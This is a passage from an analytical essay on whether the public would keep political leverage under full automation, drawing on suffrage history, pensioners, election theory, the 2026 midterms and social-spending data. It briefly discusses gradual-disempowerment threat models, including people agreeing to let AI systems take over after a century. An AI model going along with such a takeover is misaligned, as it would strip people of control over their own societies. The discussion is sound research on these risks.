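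Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, start instead from an elite that disagrees about economic policy. Landowners dislike paying taxes for railways and schools that mainly help industry. Capitalists want this spending, and so do industrial workers, because more productive factories pay higher wages. Farm workers gain less from it, so they want less of it. The party in power decides how much a worker must earn to vote. A capitalist party gives the vote to just enough industrial workers to outweigh the landowners, because workers would vote for higher taxes than capitalists want. A landowners' party lets everyone vote if farm workers are numerous enough to outvote the towns, and otherwise lets no workers vote.

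Five of their cases show how differently elites used the same tool:

| Case | Who acted | What they did | What they hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1848 | Liberals | Extended the vote to about 31 percent of the population | A national market |
| France, 1850 | Conservatives | Took the vote from 2.8 million men | An end to their opponents' by-election victories |
| Germany, 1867 and 1871 | Bismarck | Gave all men the vote | Rural votes to swamp the liberals |
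| Chile, 1874 | Conservatives | Removed every requirement except literacy | Votes from poorer country people |
| Denmark, after 1901 | Liberals | Refused to extend the vote | Fewer votes for the Social Democrats |

Llavador and Oxoby find that all eleven countries they examine fit the theory, but the fit is looser than that suggests. They reclassify Germany, Chile and Argentina at the date of the very reform the theory is supposed to explain. They also say that Spain, whose elite was not divided, put off extending the franchise until around the First World War. But Spain gave all adult men the vote in 1890, although its two main parties kept arranging election results in advance.

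The theory still convincingly explains why politicians who disliked democracy sometimes promoted it. Full automation would affect its two kinds of alliance differently. Industrial workers sided with capitalists for the sake of their wages, and without wages that shared interest would disappear. Bismarck's alliance with the peasants did not depend on wages in the same way. He expected people loyal to the king to obey their lords and employers at the polls as well.

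A modern faction might want the public's votes for a similar reason. If it controlled the payments that most people lived on, it could extend their political rights and expect them to vote as it wished. People would have votes because they were dependent, and would get little in return for using them.

Such plans can go wrong. German socialists did well enough under Bismarck's franchise that he brought in laws against them in 1878. In Argentina, the conservative president Roque Sáenz Peña introduced universal male suffrage in 1912, and the opposition Radicals won the presidency four years later. People sometimes gain power because an elite faction has misjudged them. A faction with very good AI advisers might make this mistake less often.

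*Inequality and Democratization* (2014), by Ben Ansell and David Samuels, is about people who grow rich without belonging to the ruling group. As an economy develops, merchants, professionals and skilled workers begin to earn far more than the typical citizen, but an autocratic government can still seize what they have. Because they have more to lose, they press for reform, more to protect their wealth from the state than to get a share of anyone else's. Ansell and Samuels illustrate this with Britain's reform of 1867 and, more briefly, with Imperial Germany, Sweden, South Korea and contemporary China.

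Full automation would probably shrink these rising groups, since a lawyer or an engineer without a salary has only savings to protect. The owners of AI companies would still have a great deal to lose to a hostile government, and they might demand independent courts and limits on officials' power. Everyone could benefit from such limits, but a court that stops a government from seizing a data center gives no income to people who own no part of it. The people *Inequality and Democratization* describes as pressing for reform also far outnumbered the owners of a few companies, so rulers would have found it harder to satisfy them with private favors.

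### What the public could still offer a faction

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* sorts theories of why elites extend the vote into two groups. In one, elites share the vote only to avoid the risk of something worse, such as revolution. In the other, they share it only when they cannot pay for a valuable public project alone. Under full automation, elites would own nearly everything that produced income and could pay for any project they wanted. The second motive would then disappear, except in Lizzeri and Persico's example, where new voters matter because they change what politicians promise.

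The public could still offer a faction votes, which are useful as long as the vote count decides who takes office. It could also make the faction's claim to rule look legitimate, which matters if officials or other elites care about legitimacy.

A large protest, like a strike, can also give the public leverage by showing a ruler's rivals how unpopular the ruler is. An automated state could find this out more easily by reading people's messages, but the ruler would probably keep the results secret. Every member of the elite sees a protest at the same time, and each knows that the others have seen it too. That may persuade several hesitant members to act together when none of them would have acted alone. But they would learn only that the public disliked the ruler, and would still have to decide whether that mattered.

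Finally, the public could decide a contest between two nearly equal factions, even if it is far weaker than either. Suppose one faction has a strength of 45, its rival has 40 and the public has 10, where strength means whatever decides the contest, such as money, computing power or armed machines. The stronger faction wins if the public supports it or stays out, but the weaker one wins by 50 to 45 if the public joins it.

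If automation makes both factions ten times as strong and leaves the public at 10, the stronger faction has 450 and the weaker one 400. The weaker side then loses by 450 to 410 even with the public's help, so neither faction has any reason to offer the public anything. The public matters only when it can add more than the gap between the factions. It would still be decisive at 450 to 445, so great inequality between elites and everyone else does not by itself make the public irrelevant. But if automation multiplies every faction's strength by the same factor, it also multiplies the gap between them.

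The concessions a decisive public can win are also limited. Suppose a faction must give the public some of its own strength before the contest in return for support. If the factions have strengths of 45 and 40 and the public has 10, the weaker faction can give away just under 5 and still win with the public's help. If it gives away 6, their combined strength is 44 and it loses. The stronger faction can match an offer of 5, so the public should get about 5 from whichever side wins. If the factions were equal, competition could raise the concession to nearly 10. The most the public can get is therefore its own weight minus the gap between the factions.

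A faction could instead promise to reward the public after it wins. It might then offer much more, since it gives up nothing at the time, but the public would have to believe the promise. In France in 1830, artisans did the street fighting that brought down the restored monarchy, but Llavador and Oxoby note that the upper bourgeoisie gained most from the new franchise, which covered only one inhabitant in 170. The German government's promises to the unions in 1920 also proved unreliable.

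Nobody would know the factions' strengths so exactly, and this uncertainty helps the public. Suppose both sides think that the stronger faction's lead could be anything from minus 50 to plus 150 points, with every value equally likely. The weaker faction then has a 25 percent chance of winning on its own and a 30 percent chance with the public's 10 points. If winning is worth 1,000 to it, the public's support is worth 50. Granting the demand in the earlier example of the ruler and the strike meant giving up 30, so the weaker faction should agree to that demand, even though it expects to trail by 50 points and the public can add only 10.

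But the public would have competitors. A small company, a group of generals or a foreign government might also be able to add 10, and if it wanted only a contract worth 5, a faction would choose it over a public that wanted 30. Millions of people who each need an income are an expensive ally, and they may be slower to organize than a dozen generals.

### Whether rival elites would combine

The two factions could also stop fighting and share power. Their 45 and 40 would add up to 85 against the public's 10, and they would not need to give the public anything. The reply therefore works only if elites keep competing even though all of them could save money by making a deal.

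*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a writer identified only as Tom, discusses how easily elites could make such a deal. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even the people at the top might lose control, but Tom finds this hard to believe if AI systems do what their owners want. He expects a few dozen people to control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Their AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power and help them reach agreements. Because they would negotiate repeatedly, each could punish a partner who cheated. He considers it far more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all the power than that everyone would lose it.

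Tom asks whether elites could save themselves, but his answer also matters to the public, because leaders who can agree not to ruin one another can also agree not to compete for public support. If they could coordinate as easily as he thinks, divisions among them would give the public very little leverage.

He also lists reasons why coordination might fail. Hundreds of senior company staff, officials and owners might need to coordinate. Some might refuse any deal with people they regarded as wicked, even if both sides would gain from it. Others might adopt ideologies that denied anything was going wrong. Countries would also have trouble checking each other's AI systems. A country's own AI would need to inspect a foreign system's code and training data to verify that the system would keep an agreement. The foreign government might refuse in case the inspecting AI passed secrets home, which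 it could not rule out without first inspecting that AI.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that cooperation usually produces a gain with no obviously correct way to divide it. In the example, both factions might prefer peace to a fight, but the stronger could demand most of the spoils while the weaker insisted on half. The same co-author thinks people may knowingly agree to let their AI systems take over after a hundred years in return for wealth and power until then. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Another reply on behalf of the paper disputes that a few dozen people control states and large companies, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution.

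Among these obstacles, competition between many factions inside a country would help the public more than competition between two large blocs across a border. The weaker side in a domestic quarrel over the spoils could look for allies at home. Mistrust between Washington and Beijing would probably do less for ordinary people in either country. Governments at war used to need their citizens as soldiers and munitions workers, but governments with automated armies and factories would not. Each government might even spend less on its people to keep up with the other.

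The same reply describes one domestic split that might involve the public. If the president personally controlled the US government's AI systems, the country would be moving from a republic toward a personal dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Officials about to lose their authority would have a reason to side with the public. They might need to act early, since a president who already controlled the systems could do without the officials as well.

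The American AI industry was divided in 2026. In February, Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out publicly because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the department. The dispute was partly about how far machines should replace soldiers, but the main participants were two competing companies and a government department, none of which needed the public's consent to settle it.

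AI companies and investors have also funded opposing groups in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The size of these sums suggests that each side thinks elections matter and voters are worth winning over.

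But these companies are competing while most voters still have jobs and pay taxes, so their spending doesn't show that they would court a public whose work and taxes nobody needed. It also doesn't show that voters get much for their support. Political groups of this kind spend mainly on advertising, which costs far less than giving people new rights or an income. A faction that could win votes with advertising would have little reason to offer more.

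## Voting power without the power to stop work

Political groups pay for advertising because votes decide who governs, and this suggests another reply to the obsolescence thesis. A strike has to make a ruler prefer to concede, but an election can replace the ruler with someone who already agrees with the voters. People without jobs can still vote, and the government they chose could tax the companies that own the AI systems, regulate them or take them over. In the earlier example of the ruler and the strike, *d* could be zero and the public would still get what it wanted.

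The reply relies on a distinction between formal and material power. Formal power is what the law grants, such as a vote. Material power is the ability to inflict losses on others whether or not the law allows it, as workers do when they strike. The thesis is about material power, and the reply is that formal power is enough on its own.

Full automation would give voters a strong motive to use their votes. Suppose that 5 people in a country of 100 own all the machines and the other 95 earn nothing. A tax on the owners, shared out equally, would benefit those 95. But it would also give the owners more reason than ever to stop the votes from counting. Voting can therefore replace the strike only if people who don't work can win money through elections and something keeps the elections going.

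### Pensioners as a test case

Pensioners are the largest group of voters who mostly do not work. According to the OECD, its member countries spent an average of 7.7 percent of GDP on public pensions in 2019, and Greece and Italy spent about twice that. American Social Security, which mainly supports retired people, paid out roughly $1.5 trillion in 2024.

Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023), attributes much of this to elections. He defines "grey voters" as people who have left the labor market, live on pensions and assets, and have fewer years in which to benefit from public investment. They also vote more than the young. In a study of 65 elections in more than 25 countries, he and Abel Bojar found that pensioners punished governments for inflation but not for high unemployment. Vlandas argues that governments respond by protecting pensions and neglecting schools and childcare,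 and that their economies stagnate as a result.

Vlandas's British example is the "triple lock", which raises the state pension every year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. The Conservatives kept it through years of poor economic performance, and nearly 70 percent of people over 70 voted for them in 2019. This is better evidence of pensioners' influence than the total pension bill, which rises with the number of pensioners even if they have no influence. Vlandas notes that spending per pensioner may fall as the population ages.

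Alexander-Shaw, in *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, doubts that pensioners vote as a bloc in their own financial interest. About four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, and only three in ten want more on pensions. She also notes that low inflation suited many businesses, so governments had reason to pursue it without pressure from pensioners. But she accepts that older voters can defend a particular interest. In 2017 Theresa May's government proposed that people should pay for social care out of the value of their homes, and the proposal contributed to the loss of her majority without anyone having to stop work.

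Alexander-Shaw's criticism weakens the claim about stagnation more than the claim that people without jobs can have political influence. But it also makes pensions harder to interpret as evidence of that influence. If pensioners support schools for their grandchildren's sake, younger people probably support pensions for their grandparents' sake, and some of the votes that protect pensioners come from people with jobs.

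Pensioners have other advantages that a permanently jobless public would lack. Most workers expect to grow old and need a pension themselves, so they have a reason to vote against cuts. The owner of a data center doesn't expect to live on public payments, so he has no such reason to protect the people who do. Pensioners can also say that they paid for their pensions over forty years of work, while someone who had never had a job could not. Many own their homes. They also have working relatives, who would have to support them if the state did not and who can strike on their behalf. When the French government tried to make public employees work longer for their pensions in 1995, railway workers stopped the trains for about three weeks, and the government gave up that part of its plan.

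Working-age people on benefits have fewer of these advantages, and the same British government froze most of their benefits in cash terms from 2016 to 2020 while the triple lock kept raising pensions. Both groups could vote, but people on working-age benefits were a minority and voted less often. Under full automation, by contrast, nearly everyone would depend on public payments, so a party that froze those payments would offend almost the whole electorate.

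That larger electorate might still divide. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people living on shares of a fixed sum would be like baby birds in a nest, each losing whatever another got. They would have reason to argue that other people's way of life deserved less support. He concedes that this would not apply if they campaigned together for a larger sum. The example of the British pensioners who wanted more money for schools than for themselves suggests that people can do this, at least when they have grandchildren.

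### Who enforces an election result

Pensioners can rely on the government to leave office when it loses an election. The main objection to the reply is that an election only produces a count of votes, and somebody has to make the losing government leave.

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski takes up the same puzzle of why people with guns obey people without them. He first imagines that a coin toss decides who governs. The losers might gain by fighting today, but they do better to wait if they have a good chance of winning a later toss and the winners cannot take everything in the meantime. The winners hold the next toss because canceling it would start a fight that could leave them worse off than a period out of office.

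Real elections also provide information. Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles". If everyone is equally strong and equally armed, the side with more votes would probably win a war, so the result gives the losers a reason not to start one. But once fighting becomes professional and technical, he writes, votes no longer predict who would win. A ruler can still learn from votes what people care about and what might make them rebel, whereas a dictator has to use secret police to find this out.

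More encouragingly, Przeworski reports that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1976. A fully automated country would presumably be much richer than that. But the rich democracies in his data had mostly become rich through their citizens' work, so we can't tell from their survival whether democracy depends on wealth or on a productive public.

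In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups and can violate the rights of either or both. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups join in. The ruler therefore tries to mistreat one group while leaving the other alone.

Suppose the groups are the coast and the interior, and each gets 8 a year from an elected government. If the ruler cancels elections and survives, each gets 2. Each group that joins a challenge, perhaps a general strike or a march on the capital, loses 1. If both join, the ruler falls and each has 7 left that year. If only the coast rises, it ends up with 1 and the interior with 2. Each group should therefore rise if it expects the other to, and stay at home if it doesn't. A ruler who expects both to rise will hold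 the election.

The ruler could offer the coast 9 to stay at home. That is more than the 7 it would get by refusing, so the coast might accept if it thought only about this year. But the interior would not help the coast afterward, and the ruler could then cut the coast to 2 as well. By refusing the bribe, the coast gives up 2 now and keeps 6 more in every later year. Weingast's two groups defend each other for this reason, even if they dislike each other.

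James Fearon thought that theories of this kind left the role of elections unexplained. If the threat of rebellion can force a ruler to hold a vote, people could presumably use the same threat to demand good policies directly. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), a draft of an article that appeared in 2011, Fearon answers that without elections people would not know when to rebel. In his model, a ruler divides a sum of money among many citizens each year, and enough protesters can depose the ruler. If each citizen sees only her own share, she cannot tell whether the ruler has cheated anyone else. If small protests also go unnoticed, the ruler keeps everything as long as the country stays peaceful.

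Elections help people know when to protest, because everyone can see when a ruler fails to hold one on time. The vote count also shows how many people feel cheated. How much the public can get then depends on what the ruler stands to lose. Suppose there is 100 to share each year and the ruler values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. Keeping 10 a year forever is worth 100 to him today, the same as taking everything once and losing office. The public can therefore get as much as 90 a year. If no number of protesters could remove him, he would have no reason to leave the public anything.

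Automated armed forces might leave a joint challenge with only a small chance of success. Let *q* be that chance when the coast and the interior both join. Each group then gets 8 if the challenge succeeds and 2 if it fails, minus 1 for taking part, for an average of 1 + 6*q*. A group that stays home gets 2, so rising makes sense only if *q* exceeds one-sixth. Suppose also that office is worth 700 to a ruler who has to keep facing elections and 1,000 to one who does not. If he loses everything when a challenge succeeds, he will cancel elections whenever *q* is below 0.3, even if he expects people to rise.

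| Chance of success (*q*) | Average for each group if both rise | Each group's result at home | Value of canceling to the ruler | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2 | 500 | The ruler holds elections |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2 | 800 | He cancels them and people rise |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2 | 1,000 | He cancels them and people stay at home |

People are least able to deter a ruler in the last case, even if they all know that nine in ten of them voted against him. An election can help people use their material power together, but it cannot give them any. The middle case is the most violent, because people still have enough chance of success to fight but not enough to deter the ruler.

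A ruler may also leave office because officials would refuse to work for him if he stayed, as most senior officials in Berlin refused to work for Kapp. Fearon's model allows for this, since its "citizens" can be any groups able to depose a ruler. But as in selectorate theory, those groups might be a small minority. A few hundred engineers and officers could insist on regular elections among themselves and have no need to include the public.

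### Black voters in the American South

Southern states took the vote away from Black men after the Civil War even though Southern landowners needed Black workers. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny the vote because of race. Black men voted in large numbers and held more than 1,500 public offices. White paramilitary groups attacked Black voters throughout the 1870s, and in 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Republican state governments in the South. Mississippi adopted a poll tax and a literacy test in 1890, and other states followed. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

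Planters depended on Black labor throughout this period. Southern states punished employers who hired away one another's workers, and when northern factories began recruiting in the South during the First World War, Macon, Georgia, required recruiters to buy a $25,000 license. In 1887 about 10,000 Louisiana sugar workers, most of them Black, went on strike just before the harvest, when a stoppage would do the most damage. Armed white men killed at least 30 people in the town of Thibodaux, and the strike collapsed. Although the strikers could badly damage the planters' income, the planters could use force with little consequence to themselves.

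The law did not help much either. Jackson Giles, a Black man from Montgomery, sued when Alabama refused to register him to vote, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if most white people in the state meant to keep Black people from voting, ordering Alabama to register him would achieve nothing, and Giles would have to seek help from the state or Congress. In Weingast's terms, the rest of the country had decided not to challenge the state. The poll tax also kept many poor white Southerners from voting.

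This history counts against any simple rule that people have political power when others need their work. Black Southerners lost the vote when planters badly needed their labor. By the time they regained it, machines picked most American cotton and planters needed them much less. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent in the two years after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

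Black Southerners needed more than votes to regain the right to vote. After years of protests and boycotts, the federal government sent officials to register them. By then, many Black people had moved north for work and could vote there. The Southern case shows that even indispensable workers can lose the vote if nobody with enough force defends it, and it gives no reason to think that dispensable workers would keep it.

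### Voters as figureheads

A ruler might not need to cancel elections if the winners could no longer do much. Kulveit has compared future voters to the British king. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much they take or how it is spent.

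One critic replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. On this account, voters would notice someone taking their power, and there would be a fight.

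Both accounts fit part of the history. Violence gave Parliament the upper hand, but the monarch's remaining powers then faded with very little violence. Since 1708, no monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament. In 1834 William IV still had the full legal right to dismiss ministers, and he used it to remove a government he disliked. Within months he had to take its leader back, because the prime minister he preferred could not get a majority in the House of Commons.

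Voters can take little comfort from the bloodshed, because Charles I had an army and still lost, and people facing automated forces might have nothing comparable. The critic's point helps them only if they notice what is happening early enough to act. The monarchy's later history is a little more hopeful, because Parliament still funds the royal household generously. Voters might similarly live well under a system they no longer controlled, for as long as those who controlled it chose to pay.

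Duvenaud expects competition between countries to make elections lose their effect. In the interview with Wilbin, he says that every party will promise to protect people's jobs or keep humans in charge, but whichever party wins will find that it can't, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind others. Voters could then keep changing the government without getting the policy they wanted. He compares this with nuclear weapons, on which no government held a referendum.

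Whether competition would be that severe depends partly on what voters ask for. Imagine two countries whose automated economies each produce 100 and double every year if they reinvest everything. One spends nothing on its people, and the other gives them a fixed 10 a year. After four years the first produces 1,600 and the second 1,450, and the gap never exceeds about 11 percent of the second country's output, because 10 soon becomes a tiny share of what it produces. If the second country instead gives its people a tenth of its output every year, it grows by 90 percent a year, and after ten years the first country's economy is 67 percent larger. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to voters who want a constant share of the wealth than to voters who want a decent income. Even an 11 percent gap might matter in a war between near equals, and Duvenaud expects land or energy to become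 scarce eventually, which would make the same standard of living more expensive to provide.

Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict people's freedom. He argues that a state can tolerate some roadblocks while most people have to go to work, but would collapse if 30 or 40 percent of them had nothing else to do and protested as effectively as they can today. Governments now let people move about freely partly because the economy needs them to, and that reason would disappear. As the interviewer noticed, this is in tension with the obsolescence thesis, because jobless protesters who could bring down a state would have a great deal of leverage without any work to withhold. Duvenaud answers that governments would crack down for that reason, so the leverage would last only until they did.

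### What American voters obtained in 2026

American voters chose to limit or oppose data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). These measures let them act directly on one part of the AI industry. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected all thirteen measures that favored the industry. Of the 40 results, 21 came from Ohio and nine were on non-binding questions, so they don't show how the whole country would vote. Still, 31 of the decisions were legally binding, in a year when AI companies and investors were spending heavily on politics.

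The people who voted for these limits did not have to threaten a strike. The companies wanted their land, electricity and water but needed little of their labor, since a data center employs few people once it is built. An automated economy would still need sites, so local voters might keep this leverage after losing their jobs. But a state legislature can take away a town's formal power over land, and companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* mentions Google's announced $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia. The institute opposes broad AI rules and has an interest in stressing such examples, but the expansion does illustrate the kind of competition Duvenaud has in mind.

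Voters had less effect on national policy. In an October poll that the Cato Institute cites, under 1 percent named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, although 55 percent of Ohio voters called the subject a crucial or major factor. Democrats won both chambers, and some members of Congress have called for hearings or restrictions, but the institute expects the White House, which prefers that the industry regulate itself, to resist broad rules. It therefore expects more activity in the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in their last two sessions. Those bills may not become law, and many cover narrow subjects such as chatbots or discrimination.

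For people without wages, the votes on taxes may matter more than those on data centers. *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results* (Byrne, 2026) shows that voters were cautious about taxing high incomes and wealth even as they elected Democrats. North Carolina voters cut the maximum income tax rate their state may charge from 7 percent to 3.5 percent, and Iowa voters made it harder for legislators to raise income tax. In California and Colorado, proposals to raise or extend taxes on high incomes and wealth did worse than the Democratic candidates for governor, and California's one-time wealth tax was still too close to call on 5 November. Washington voters, however, kept a tax on household income above $1 million. Most of the voters in these states had jobs or lived with someone who did, and they may have expected to pay some of the taxes. Voters with no earnings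 to tax would have less reason to be cautious.

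## Legitimacy, norms and the habit of sharing

A third reply to the obsolescence thesis is that the motives and habits that lead governments to share might outlast the bargaining power that helped to create them. Officials who hand over power after losing an election rarely work out what would happen if they refused. They think the winners have a right to govern, or it has never occurred to them to do anything else. Rulers also want people to see them as legitimate, and a country that has had pensions, courts and public hospitals for generations is in the habit of paying for them. A government that needed nobody's work could therefore go on looking after its people, and might even listen to strikers who could do it no harm.

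### Three views of why people share

Leicht describes three views of how deep the habit of sharing goes. On the "thin veneer" view, democracy, welfare and charity only cover up a balance of threats. Elites granted them because people could strike, stop buying or revolt, and would take them back once those threats no longer worked. This view is close to the obsolescence thesis. Leicht finds it somewhat Marxist and thinks it shares Marx's certainty that the revolution was about to happen.

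The opposite view, "deep utopia", is that people want others to do well and would share more if goods weren't scarce. If machines produced plenty of everything, people would give up so little by helping others that hardly anyone would object.

Leicht holds the "thick veneer" view that institutions rest on more than leverage but would not survive forever without it. After full automation, tax offices would keep collecting and paying out for some time, partly from inertia and partly because people would still have the values they grew up with. But he thinks those values depend on shared experience. Most people now work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. Owners who had never shared that life might pity the public without respecting it, and they would eventually ask why they should keep paying.

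Leicht expects benefits to shrink gradually and not to recover. Voters and strikers can now make a government reverse a bad decision, but a public with no leverage could not. He doesn't say how long the decline would take. If the values come from having lived in a working society, they might last about as long as the people who remember one.

### The record of social spending

Leicht uses the company Mechanize as his example of the utopian view. In *Life after work*, its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They still think most people would be far better off, because investments, rent and government payments could support them. Mechanize aims to achieve full automation as soon as possible, so its founders have an interest in people expecting it to turn out well.

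Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is public social spending, which includes pensions, health care and benefits for families, disabled people and the unemployed. In developed countries it rose from under 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. They expect richer countries to keep sharing more. They doubt that the wealthy could prevent this, since people with that much political power would already have abolished progressive income tax.

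They calculate that if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. For roughly 270 million adults, that comes to about $40 trillion, which is more than the whole economy produces today but only about 13 percent of an economy ten times as large. Americans could fund this without becoming much more generous, as long as they kept sharing a similar proportion.

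The economic historian Peter Lindert, in *Social spending and the welfare state*, gives the following figures for public social spending as a percentage of GDP, leaving out education:

| Country | 1910 | 1950 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.8 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 8.7 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| Britain | 1.4 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| United States | 0.6 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 19.4 |

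The last two columns fit the thin veneer view poorly. Strikes in rich Western countries have declined since about 1980, according to van der Velden's index, yet social spending has kept rising. Leicht adds that it kept rising as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have made the public less of a threat. Aging explains some of the increase, because more people now draw pensions. But Lindert finds that support per older person has also risen relative to average earnings since 1980 in France, Italy and, slightly, Britain.

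Governments also spent more when the pandemic kept millions of people from working. According to the OECD's *Social spending*, average social spending in member countries rose from 20 percent of GDP in 2019 to 23 percent in 2020. Part of that increase came from the fall in GDP. Employers also expected to need those workers again within months.

The fall in British poor relief after 1820 fits the utopian view much less well. Parliament cut relief sharply in 1834, and by Lindert's figures Britain's social spending did not return to its 1820 share of GDP until about 1930. Britain became far richer during that century, so wealth did not by itself make its rulers share more. The episode looks like the decline Leicht fears, except that it eventually ended. By the time it did, working people could vote and strike, while full automation would leave them only the vote.

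Lindert has also studied what drove the increase in social spending between 1880 and 1930. Our World in Data's *The Rise Of Social Spending (1880-1930)* summarizes his finding that democracy, demography and religion mattered more than rising incomes. This suggests that moral habits affect how much people share, and that the recipients often had some power over the people who paid.

Social spending also suggests that societies don't share simply because they have plenty, since they would then presumably give more to poor children. In 2010 the United States spent 6.7 percent of GDP on old-age benefits and 0.7 percent on welfare and family benefits. Lindert sees no obvious efficiency or paternalistic reason for the long shift in spending toward the elderly, who vote in large numbers. In South America, Mediterranean Europe and Eastern Europe, where support for older people grew most, pensions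 favor those who had better-paid jobs, including civil servants and soldiers.

Barnett and colleagues give the example of children, who received more support as they became less useful, although they could neither vote nor bargain. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and governments outlawed child labor and built schools. But parents love their children, and governments expected those children to become workers and soldiers, whereas the owner of a data center has neither reason to support a stranger.

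### Whether people would share because it was cheap

Utopians also argue that full automation would make a decent life so cheap that nobody would bother to deny it to anyone. Leicht doubts that prices would fall this way. A medieval peasant's standard of living should cost very little today, but nobody can buy it because better products have replaced the cheap old versions. Today's standard of living might become hard to buy in the same way. He also doubts that owners would use scarce computing power to make things for people with little money.

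Leicht also objects that governments cut even small expenses. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had run most American foreign aid since 1961, and canceled most of its programs. Foreign aid had made up only about 1 percent of the federal budget. He argues that people ask why they should pay for others even when the sum is small and the reported benefits are large.

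People abroad who receive American aid cannot vote in the United States, and few Americans depend on their work, so they resemble a public without leverage. But they are also foreigners, and many Americans who would end their aid would never treat their neighbors that way. The aid lasted more than sixty years, though for the first thirty the recipients had some leverage because they could turn to the Soviet Union. Spending fell after the Cold War, as the thin veneer view would predict, but grew again after 2001, so it is hard to present the closure as the end of a steady decline. The closure does show how quickly a government can end a long-established form of sharing when the people who lose by it cannot resist.

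### Why rulers want to be thought rightful

The political theorist David Beetham argues in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions. Rulers must gain and use power according to the rules. Rulers and ruled must share beliefs that justify those rules, including that the arrangement serves a general interest. And people must express their consent, for example by voting or swearing allegiance. Kapp met none of these conditions in 1920. A government that ran an automated economy might follow every rule and still struggle to meet the second condition if the public came to believe that only the owners benefited.

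Legitimacy matters to rulers in practice because people who think a government is rightful mostly obey it without police. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that dictatorships survive by winning public support, repressing opponents and binding other elites to the regime. He thinks repression alone is too burdensome in the long run. He disagrees with scholars who say dictators do not need public support at all, but concedes that the evidence for its importance is still anecdotal.

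Automated enforcement would weaken this practical reason. Suppose keeping order costs a ruler 40 a month if people consider him a usurper and 10 if they consider him rightful, so their good opinion is worth 30 a month to him. If machines make enforcement ten times cheaper, the costs fall to 4 and 1, and the people's good opinion is worth only 3. He would still want it, but he would no longer grant anything expensive to get it.

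The historian Karl Wittfogel argued that some ancient despots depended on nobody and had almost unlimited power because they controlled the irrigation water. Gerschewski rejects this theory as a guide to modern dictatorships, arguing that rulers and ruled now depend on each other in many more ways. Full automation would make rulers much less dependent on the ruled, who would need the machines' output as badly as farmers needed water.

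Rulers also have reasons to want legitimacy besides making people easier to govern. Many believe in the rules, or at least want to think well of themselves. Beetham argues that a public act of consent, such as an oath, creates a moral commitment even for someone who took part out of self-interest. If a ruler's claim to office is doubtful, rivals may find it easier to recruit allies against him, and foreign governments may withhold recognition or trade. Automation does not directly affect these reasons, so even a ruler with perfect police might still want to appear legitimate.

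But a ruler can satisfy these audiences without being generous to the public. The African Union, for example, suspends member states after military coups, but this puts no pressure on a lawful government that neglects its poor. Rivals may care more about their own share than about the public's. In his later book *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski says that dictators legitimize their rule to control the masses and co-opt potential rivals. If that is right, a ruler who no longer worried about the masses could spend what he had been spending on them on his rivals instead.

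Beetham also points out that most past societies let only some people give or refuse consent. Husbands spoke for wives, and masters for servants. Rulers in those societies could be legitimate in the eyes of everyone whose consent was needed, even though that group excluded most people. Legitimacy could therefore survive full automation, with a much smaller group deciding who had it.

People's ideas of who counts may change to suit the economy. The Intelligence Curse cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that values have changed with each major way of getting food and energy. Almost all farming societies, for instance, came to accept steep hierarchies that foragers had not. Drago and Laine use this history as part of their case that incentives win in the long run. They also doubt that abundance would help, because countries have become more hostile to one another in recent years despite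 being richer than ever. But the changes Morris describes were usually slow, so even if he is right, the habit of sharing might last for generations.

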